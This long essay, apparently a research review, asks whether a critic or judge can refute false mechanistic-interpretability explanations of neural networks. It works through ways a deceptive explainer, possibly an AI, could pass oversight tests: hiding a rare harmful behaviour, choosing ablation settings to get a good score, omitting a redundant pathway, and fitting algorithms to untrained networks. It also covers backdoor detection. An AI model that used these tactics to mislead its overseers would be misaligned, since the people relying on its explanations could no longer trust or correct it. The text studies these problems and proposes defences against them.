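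Somebody would have to build either network on purpose, and ordinary training probably doesn't produce anything like them. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* commented that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many subclaims, which is easy with primes but may often be recognisably hard. Someone replied that factoring has an extremely wide gap between knowing nothing and having a factor. A critic who tries 88 when the factor is 89 learns nothing from being close. Finding an input that triggers a unit in a trained network is often easier, because a near miss may partly activate the unit, and the critic can then adjust the input to raise the activation further.

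### Two mechanisms with the same output

An explanation can describe a real mechanism correctly and still be wrong about a particular case, because a different mechanism produced the same output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this situation, and its main example also comes from prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number a below n and passes n if aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560. Explaining a pass by saying "n is prime" is therefore nearly always right, but it is wrong for 561.

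ARC worries about a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. It may predict smiling faces because people will be happy, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. If no efficient method can tell which mechanism produced a given prediction, a critic can't refute the first explanation when it is false, and the explainer may not know that it is false either. ARC writes that interpretability "runs into exactly the same problem" as other approaches. Even a thorough understanding of the model doesn't give researchers an efficient method if none exists.

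This is the closest either literature comes to the transfer, and it is weaker than it first looks. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to tell them apart. Even the Fermat case fails as an example, because better primality tests exist. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so 561 must be composite.

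ARC nevertheless took the possibility seriously, partly because people knew the Fermat test long before they found a test without such exceptions in the 1970s. The post's author gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. An honest explainer may also fail to find an explanation for a critic to check. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk to ARC's plans, and ARC has no simple intuitive story for why that should be feasible.

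### One input in a million

A fabricator doesn't need cryptography if the judge accepts an explanation based on its average score across inputs. Suppose a model behaves as explained except on one input in a million, where it does something harmful. If each input scores 1 when the explanation holds and 0 when it fails, the hidden behaviour lowers the average from 1 to 0.999999. Real explanations average well below 1 even without hidden behaviour, and a drop this small is lost in the ordinary variation between inputs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of n scores has a typical error of 0.1/√n, so the judge would need ten billion inputs to reduce the error to one millionth, the size of the drop.

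Watching for the behaviour itself takes far fewer runs. The chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1,000,000). To bring this down to 5%, the critic needs n = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about three million inputs. A test on a thousand inputs would catch the behaviour about one time in a thousand. Three million runs are feasible for many models, but the number grows in proportion to the rarity, so a behaviour that occurs on one input in a trillion would require about three trillion runs. The explainer does no more work to omit the rarer behaviour. A model that answers a billion requests would show the one-in-a-million behaviour about a thousand times.

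A critic who understands the network can do better than trying random inputs. *Eliciting bad contexts* discusses using a model's weights and activations to find inputs that bring out harmful behaviour, which is the critic's search for a witness. One suggestion is to locate the internal pattern that goes with the behaviour, then record activations over many natural inputs to see which ones trigger it. This would help if related inputs triggered the pattern weakly, but if only the one input in a million does, the critic still has to find that input by sampling. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this search among its research problems. One of its questions is whether a method for finding text that strongly activates a chosen pattern could be extended to the features of sparse autoencoders.

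ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much computation understanding can save. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Finding that rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. ARC has also reported an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights with less computation than random sampling. Its accuracy is averaged over many settings of the weights, so the result guarantees little about any particular trained network.

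A single false claim about structure can hide a large error. In the same example, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the other two hold in one of every thousand cases where the first does, catastrophes happen once in a billion inputs, a billion times more often than the explanation implies. The three million runs would almost certainly not reveal this, because the first condition would hold in only about three of them. An explainer can assert independence in one sentence, but a critic would need around a billion runs to see one catastrophe.

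### How networks differ from physics questions

The difference that most helps the critic is that both sides have the same network and can run it. In the physics debates, the judge had to decide the last small claim by intuition. Here, running the network settles a claim about what a component does on a given input, so the debate could end in a measurement, provided the judge chooses some of the inputs or lets the critic choose them.

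Testing single claims by experiment also makes it harder to hide a falsehood in a long explanation. Barnes and Christiano worried about arguments too large for anyone to read, but a computer can test ten thousand claims about components on a thousand inputs each in ten million measurements, and one run can yield many of them. A fabricator who relies on length will probably lose to a critic with a moderate amount of compute. A falsehood is harder to detect in a universal claim that fails only on rare inputs, or in a description too vague to test. For example, if an explanation says "This feature responds to deception", people can disagree about whether a white lie or a lie told by a character in a novel counts, and experiments on the network can't settle what "deception" means. The trick with the word "iceberg" in the physics debates can be repeated with the names that explainers give to features.

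A last difference is that honest explanations of networks are approximate, which can help both honest and deceptive explainers. If an explainer claims only that an explanation is right on average, one misdescribed component doesn't refute it, so an honest explainer can admit errors without losing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a remark by Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that the measure of precision also has to be chosen. But even if the explainer states both in advance, the claim that an explanation is right on 99.9% of inputs can be true when the model does something terrible on one in a million. A deceptive explainer can make that claim and let the judge take it for a claim about every input.

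A deliberate error is also harder to detect when explanations are only approximate. If an honest account of ten thousand components misdescribes 500 of them, a dishonest one might misdescribe 501, and a critic who finds a few hundred mistakes has no easy way to tell which one was planted. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that the number and coarseness of the features a sparse autoencoder produces depend on how the experimenter sets it up, and that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the results. An explainer can therefore answer an awkward finding by saying that the critic has divided the network differently.

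Small permitted errors can make the search for the first mismatch fail. Suppose a signal passes through 30 components, and the explanation predicts the strength of each one's output, given its input, to within 3%. If every component passes on 3% less than predicted, the final signal is about 60% weaker than the explanation predicts, since 0.97³⁰ is about 0.4. The critic can show that the conclusion is badly wrong, but every claim about a component is within its stated tolerance. Honest errors would tend to go in both directions and partly cancel, but a deceptive explainer can choose descriptions that all err in the same direction. A judge can guard against this by setting a tolerance for the whole chain as well as for each component, so that a wrong prediction of the final signal is enough to reject the explanation.

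## How easily do false explanations pass the usual tests?

A deceptive explainer has less need to hide a flaw from the critic if the judge's test lets false explanations through. How hard it is to find a false explanation that passes depends partly on how many explanations pass. If thousands do, a liar can look for a convenient one among them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the passing explanations for networks small enough for a computer to try every possibility.

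### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network names the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that its neurons compute on the way to the answer. Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out.

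In the circuit-first search, the experimenter deletes everything outside a circuit and measures the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. The XOR network contained 85 circuits with an error of zero. To interpret a circuit, the experimenter splits each neuron's activations at a threshold into 0s and 1s, then checks that these values always match the output of a logic gate applied to the neurons below. These 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

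The interpretations of another XOR network show how much such rivals can differ. In one of its circuits, the first layer computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only when both are 0). One neuron in the second layer counts as an OR of those two if the threshold is 0.777, but already computes XOR if it is 0.987. In one valid interpretation, the output neuron copies this neuron and ignores its neighbour, while in another it ignores this neuron and negates the neighbour. Both interpretations pass the test because it only compares activations. Removing the two neurons one at a time could help to decide between them.

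The algorithm-first search tests candidate algorithms by swapping values. For example, one algorithm for XOR computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. On the input (1, 1), the second statement is false, so the output is 0. Replacing that statement's value with its value on (0, 1) changes the output to 1. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network by overwriting the neuron that supposedly holds "not both are 1" with its activation on (0, 1), then checks whether the network's output also becomes 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms on the first network and found 159 ways to match their steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

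As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of passing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. That is roughly a 29-fold and an 8-fold increase for each extra neuron per layer. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates, because the team skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

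These numbers don't measure how hard it is to find a passing explanation in a large network, where nobody can try every possibility. But an explainer needs only one passing explanation, and any method that searches for them may return a false one.

### Do language models have as many?

A language model has to do many things with the same weights, which may leave less room for rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks with three neurons per layer to compute several gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it. They accept that these networks differ drastically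 from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect rival circuits in large models too. A circuit's effect on the answer is roughly the sum of its parts' contributions, and different sets of numbers often have nearly the same sum. For example, thirty components have about a billion subsets, so if we divide the range of possible sums into 1,000 intervals, the average interval contains the sums of more than a million subsets. When the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between sums don't change the prediction, so many different circuits give the same answer. The paper uses this reasoning to prove its main theorem, that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task.

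Results on real models are more mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Makou and colleagues found rival circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they leave open whether circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders or transcoders have as many rivals. A certified bound on a replacement network's error would limit how much any such rival could differ from the original model.

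### When the rivals are all true

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified description whose output stays within a stated error of the circuit's. Since people can choose how much detail to leave out, one circuit has many interpretations. For example, "the model adds the two numbers" and "the model adds the units and then carries" may both be true of the same circuit.

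*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a more awkward case, in which two components are redundant. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output still equals X if we set only A or only B to zero, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. We can tell the three apart by forcing one component to 1 when X is 0. If we force B to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {A} predicts 0. The circuit {B} fails in the same way when we force A to 1, so only {A, B} is right every time.

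So it is true of this network that A is enough to produce the output but false that only A matters, and the ordinary ablation test can't distinguish the two claims. A deceptive explainer can exploit this without saying anything untrue. Suppose a model that screens loan applications has one pathway for income and another for postcode, and either pathway alone reproduces the model's decisions on the test cases because income and postcode are correlated in them. The explainer presents only the income circuit, which is small and perfectly faithful, and the judge concludes that postcode plays no part.

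The critic can't find a flaw in the income circuit because everything the explainer claimed about it is true. The critic has to show that a second pathway exists, for example by rerunning the search with a penalty for reusing parts of the first circuit. Once they find it, a single run in which only the postcode pathway changes may be enough to convince the judge. In this example, refuting the misleading impression takes about as much work as creating it, but the critic first has to suspect that something is missing.

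### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Other explanations are plainly false and still get a perfect score. These tests rest on causal abstraction, the idea that a network carries out an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger (2025) treats several methods as cases of this theory, including patching and distributed alignment search, which looks for an algorithm's steps in patterns across many neurons. The experimenter trains a function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and back. They swap some of these numbers between two inputs, convert the list back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the swaps change the network's output in the same way that the corresponding swaps would change the algorithm's output.

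Most researchers allow only linear maps, in keeping with the view that features are directions in the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, one can fit any algorithm for a task to any network with perfect interchange accuracy. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as texts can.
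- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The map can succeed under these conditions because it performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. The activations still identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and set the activations so that the network produces that output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They consider the assumptions reasonable in practice, though they note settings in which the second or third fails.

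Their experiments went further than the theorem by fitting algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task, which was to continue "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". The candidate algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the right one. Two small models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, yet the team could fit the algorithm to both. The fit was perfect for untrained models of every size, which had random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect fit at every stage of training.

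An explainer who used such a map could report a perfect score for a mechanism that doesn't exist, after training only one auxiliary network. A critic could challenge that score by testing the map on unfamiliar names. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. It did work on new sentences with familiar names, so held-out examples are only a useful test if they differ from the training data in a relevant way, such as by using new names. A judge can also ask the explainer to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores just as well, the score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

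Allowing only linear maps removes much of the freedom to fabricate. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The restriction also rules out true explanations of any feature that the network doesn't represent linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

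### Patching a dormant pathway

Even a linear method can give a misleading result. In subspace patching, for example, the experimenter overwrites only part of a component's activation, such as its value along one direction. Méloux and colleagues recount that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 how such interventions may activate dormant pathways, which leads to explanations that misrepresent the actual mechanism.

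A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first is 1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupt input, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, but later components add twice its value to the score. The rest of the score comes from elsewhere in the network and is 1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupt one.

Now the experimenter patches the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together. Replacing the corrupt value along this direction with the clean one changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number then adds 2 to the score, raising it from −1 to 1 and closing the whole gap. An explainer could report that the network keeps the decisive information in this direction. In normal runs, though, neither number affects the difference between the two scores. Patching the numbers one at a time reveals the mistake,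 because neither patch changes the score.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing in part that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let people predict and manipulate what the model does. This is true in the example above, since moving the activations along the diagonal changes the score. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once people say how they intend to use an explanation. Someone who wants to steer the model can use the diagonal, but it would give a judge the wrong answer about which parts produced a particular decision.

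### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a test that covers more of an explanation's consequences at once. The explainer draws the supposed computation as a graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. The graph implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a component only checks whether the input's first number is greater than 3, its activation on an input that begins with 8 should be able to replace its activation on one that begins with 5. For parts that the graph leaves out, an activation from any input should be able to replace the original.

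An algorithm then works backwards from the output, making as many of these replacements as the graph allows. If the model performs worse on average than before, the explanation has missed something that matters. This test catches the claim "only A matters" in the network with two copies of X, which setting B to zero never does. When X is 0, the algorithm sometimes replaces B with its value from an input where X is 1, which makes the output wrong. If 0 and 1 are equally common, this happens in a quarter of the runs.

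Redwood Research nevertheless concedes that the test is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried it on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. The test accurately identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a hypothesis was, but it had limits.

A false hypothesis can pass a test of average performance if its errors cancel. For example, the replacements might make the model worse on half the inputs and better by the same amount on the other half. A judge can guard against this by comparing the results input by input, or by letting the critic choose whichever permitted replacements reduce performance most.

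The test also can't show that an explanation is specific enough. An explanation that describes a sorting routine as a single step passes no matter which sorting method the network uses. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out that an explanation that breaks the step into the stages of quicksort would fail if the network used merge sort. Explainers can therefore protect themselves by being vague, so the judge has to insist on detail.

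A very fine-grained hypothesis can also pass without being tested. If it permits swaps only between inputs that share some property, and no two inputs in the dataset share it, no swap is possible. The model therefore performs exactly as before, whether the hypothesis is true or false. A larger dataset might contain matching inputs, but somebody first has to notice that the test made no swaps.

### Scores that favour the worse circuit

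A fabricator may also benefit from errors in the score itself. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used four automated methods to find circuits in pretrained language models, then compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. They scored faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. On a separate set of prompts, they measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often it gave the same answer as the model, mistakes included. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

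Most of these errors did little harm. For each method, the circuit that the score favoured was on average only one or two percentage points worse than the other. Some disagreement is expected, because a small change in probability can flip an answer while a larger one can leave it unchanged. Geng and colleagues accept this, and argue that disagreement matters only if people who follow the score end up with substantially worse circuits.

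The errors were much larger when Geng and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with zeros. One task was to complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned, and earlier researchers had found a circuit of 235 connections for it. Geng and colleagues made 30 altered versions of this circuit by swapping half of its connections for others. With zeros outside the circuit, the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well got the better score in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Such alterations take almost no work, so an explainer who can choose the type of ablation can easily get a good score for a bad circuit.

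The problem also occurs in models whose mechanism is known. In one artificial model of this kind, the score with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one. On average, the circuit it ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other. Two other common scores were wrong in many of the same comparisons, so a judge can't rely on agreement between scores.

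Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call context distortion. The parts that remain in a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and after the replacement those signals may be unlike anything in the working model. A circuit can then score well because it happens to cope with the altered signals. To test this, the team selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, they found a partial restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. This suggests that the altered context caused many of the errors, although 96% is not the success rate of a typical restoration, because the team tried up to 50 per case.

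### Choosing the settings

Anyone who looks for a circuit has to choose an ablation, a metric, prompts and a circuit size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the conclusion depends on such choices. It tested 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on one small language model, GPT-2 small, and one task, picking the right name, as in the sentence about Ann and Bob. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components are involved. The study was motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Two competent analysts should be able to file compatible accounts of that logic.

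Of those combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and two of these circuits chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, for 41.1% of circuits, was that many components in the early layers are responsible for the behaviour. The next most common, for 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers are responsible. Fixing the metric, the most influential setting, only reduced the rate of different statements to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and ignored the part of the statement about size, the statements still differed on the layers 27.1% of the time.

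These figures let us estimate how much work fabrication takes. About 48% of the circuits pointed to the early layers and about 44% to the late ones, so an explainer who wanted one of these answers and chose settings at random would need to find about two circuits on average. The rarest statement came from 36 of the 7,561 circuits, so it would take about 210 circuits, or 440 attempts if we include the combinations of settings that yielded no circuit. A computer can do this without much trouble for a small model, and AI systems that write explanations could run the search themselves. The explainer then reports only the circuit that supports the desired answer.

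Mahale found almost no relation between what the different circuits did. This weakens the defence that they all do the same computation, which Makou and colleagues found to be true for the copying task. Circuits of the same size still gave more consistent statements than random sets of connections did, with 27.5% disagreement instead of 42.3%, so they contain some information about the model. Mahale doesn't claim that the result holds for other tasks or larger models.

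Even the way software breaks ties, which is rarely thought of as a setting, can change the conclusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had three quarters of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap was 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by their position in a list. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. An explainer could have used the first figure to claim that the two models use the same circuit.

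Other conclusions in the same study were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked several training methods by the size of the resulting circuits, and the rankings agreed when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They also identified components that the model used for multi-rule proofs but not for single-rule proofs. Removing these from the sparse model lowered its accuracy on multi-rule proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%.

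A judge can therefore make fabrication harder by fixing the settings before the explainer begins, or by accepting only claims that hold across many settings. Fixing the settings stops the explainer from picking favourable ones, although the judge's settings may still favour a false explanation. Requiring agreement across settings is safer, but it makes more work for honest explainers as well, and few statements in Mahale's study would have passed.

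### Are prediction and control enough?

Some philosophers of science would say that a judge can accept any explanation that lets people predict what a model will do, control it or make better decisions, even if it isn't the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view as a reply to their own results. Physicists similarly use whichever of Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of classical mechanics is more convenient, since the two posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

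The pragmatic standard is still hard to meet. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether AI agents could predict how a language model's behaviour would change when someone edited its prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. A high faithfulness score is not enough for an explainer whose account of the internals has to improve on a baseline as simple as reading the transcript.

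The pragmatic reply is strongest when people have tested the predictions that matter to them. Two explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input are equally useful for similar inputs. But a judge who wants to know whether a model will ever send a password to a stranger needs predictions about inputs nobody has tried, and on those inputs the two explanations' predictions may differ.

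A critic who has a rival explanation that also passes the test can search for an input on which the two explanations predict different outputs. Running the network on that input refutes at least one of them. The search may be harder when the explanations are longer.

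## How hard is it, in theory, to refute a false explanation?

To refute an explanation, a critic usually looks for an input on which it fails. The search can be quick or infeasible, depending on what the explanation claims and how the network is built. Complexity theory deals mostly with the hardest networks of each size, and the networks people train for practical use may not be among them.

### Who has to search

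In most familiar problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, the person making the claim does the hard part. If someone claims that a large sudoku has a solution, a sceptic can ask to see it and check it in a few minutes. A universal claim, such as that the sudoku has no solution, reverses these roles. The claimant has nothing short to show as proof. If the claim is false, the sceptic has to find a solution, which the claimant then only has to check.

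The claim that a unit never fires works the same way, and even an honest explainer may have no short proof of it. Most researchers expect that some true claims of this kind have no short proof, but nobody has proved this, since doing so would settle the open question of whether NP and coNP are different classes. The judge therefore can't treat a missing proof as a sign of dishonesty.

Some false claims may have no short refutation. Suppose an explainer says that a certain circuit of 50 neurons gives the same output as the whole network on every input. The critic can refute this with one input on which the outputs differ. Now suppose the explainer says that no smaller circuit does this. To refute that, the critic has to find a smaller circuit and convince the judge that it matches the network on every input. Even a critic who has found such a circuit may be unable to prove that it matches.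 Questions of the form "is there an X that works for every Y?" belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned the usual goals of circuit research into precise questions and worked out how hard each one is. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer below and passes on the sum if it is positive. Transformers contain such blocks. Most of the questions have a local version, about one or more given inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

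A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for other classes. Π₂ᵖ consists of the complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems and covers questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y?", while #P covers counting the solutions to an NP problem.

| Question | On given inputs | On every input |
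|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: do some u neurons or fewer reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit: is there one of that size that contains no smaller one? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ablation: does removing some u neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping: does fixing the activations of some u neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
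| Patching: does patching some k neurons or fewer produce the target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit: do some k neurons or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons or fewer from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits of limited size are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
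| Quasi-minimal circuit: find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | polynomial time | open |
| Gnostic neurons: which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial time | open |

The proof for sufficient circuits on a single input shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with an NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the group into a network with four layers. One input neuron switches on a neuron for each person. Each pair of acquaintances also has a neuron, which fires only if the neurons for both people fire. The output neuron fires if the number of active pair neurons is at least k(k−1)/2, the number of pairs among k people.

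For k = 3, the task is to find a circuit of at most eight neurons that makes the output fire. The circuit must include the input, the output and three acquaintance neurons, which leaves room for only three people. Three acquaintances can fit among three people only if all three know one another, so finding the circuit solves the puzzle. With 1,000 people and k = 20, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20 to consider. The network has a single input, so the only difficulty is choosing the neurons.

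Because this network has only four layers, keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether it helps to keep other quantities small, such as the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight, and the size, depth and width of the circuit. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten neurons, and the exponent grows with the size of the circuit. A better method might take time that is exponential only in the size of the circuit, say 2¹⁰ × 10,000² steps, or about 10¹¹. Under a standard conjecture, no such method exists for sufficient circuits, even if all of these quantities are small at once. These results limit the width of the circuit but not that of the network. A network that is both shallow and narrow has few neurons, so a computer can try every circuit.

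Accepting a circuit that is slightly too large doesn't help much either. For sufficient and necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, or that can get as close to it as desired given more computing time. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including fast ones that are wrong in only a few cases. These results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

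But these approximations concern the circuit's size, not its output. In the formal questions, a circuit has to give exactly the network's answer, whereas in practice researchers accept circuits whose outputs are close. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work, so explanations that claim only approximate faithfulness may be easier to find and check than the table suggests.

### Which side the difficulty falls on

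The explainer has to solve many of the NP-complete problems in the table. An explainer who wants to present a small circuit that reproduces a given output must first find one. The judge can expose a false one by running it once, so a deceptive explainer has no advantage over an honest one here.

The critic's difficulties come from claims that something doesn't exist. An explainer may claim that no smaller circuit would do, or that removing up to ten neurons outside the circuit changes nothing. To refute the second claim, the critic has to find ten or fewer neurons whose removal does matter. This is the robustness problem, and it becomes feasible if the set of candidate neurons is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, but a set of 100 has about 10³⁰. If the claim covers every input, feasibility also requires the network to have few input neurons. Splitting a large set into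 small ones and testing each separately isn't enough, because two neurons in different sets may each compensate for the other's removal.

In practice, existing programs can often solve NP-complete problems reasonably well once they are translated into satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues suggest trying this for the local questions. They point out that it doesn't carry over to questions about circuits that are sufficient on every input, which belong to a higher complexity class.

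Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because they only have to be sufficient and contain at least one neuron they can't do without. An experimenter can start with the whole network, which reproduces its own output, and remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before the change meets both conditions. ACDC, an automated method, works in much the same way, testing connections one at a time. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC often produces interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this also explains why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

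An explainer can exploit the difference between a minimal and a quasi-minimal circuit. A circuit of 500 neurons is quasi-minimal if even one of its neurons is indispensable, and most of the other 499 may be padding. The explainer can truthfully say that the circuit reproduces the output and breaks without that neuron, and let the judge assume that the rest matter too. The critic can expose padding by removing a neuron and showing that the circuit still works, which takes one run per neuron. To correct the judge's impression, the critic doesn't need to find the smallest circuit, which is much harder.

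### Recognising a hidden behaviour

In the examples so far, the critic had to find the evidence. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied a critic who is given a suspect input and only has to recognise whether it triggers hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks hide behaviour that no efficient test can detect. Christiano and colleagues asked what defence is still possible, and described the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

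The attacker starts with an ordinary function that outputs 0 or 1 for every input. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker produces an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a tiny share ε of all inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender sees the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say whether it is the original or the altered one. The explanation being tested is the claim that the function handles this input in the ordinary way.

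Defence is possible only because the attacker can't choose the trigger. Consider functions that output 1 on exactly one special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, they could start with the function whose special input is the trigger and then change it to one with a different special input. With or without this change, the defender would almost always see a function with one special input, together with another input on which it outputs 0, so they could only guess whether the function had been changed.

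When the trigger is random, a defender with unlimited computing power can test whether a suspect input is the trigger. They record the function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs, which usually contains none of the altered ones, and use these to predict the output for the suspect input. If the function's actual output differs, the suspect input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

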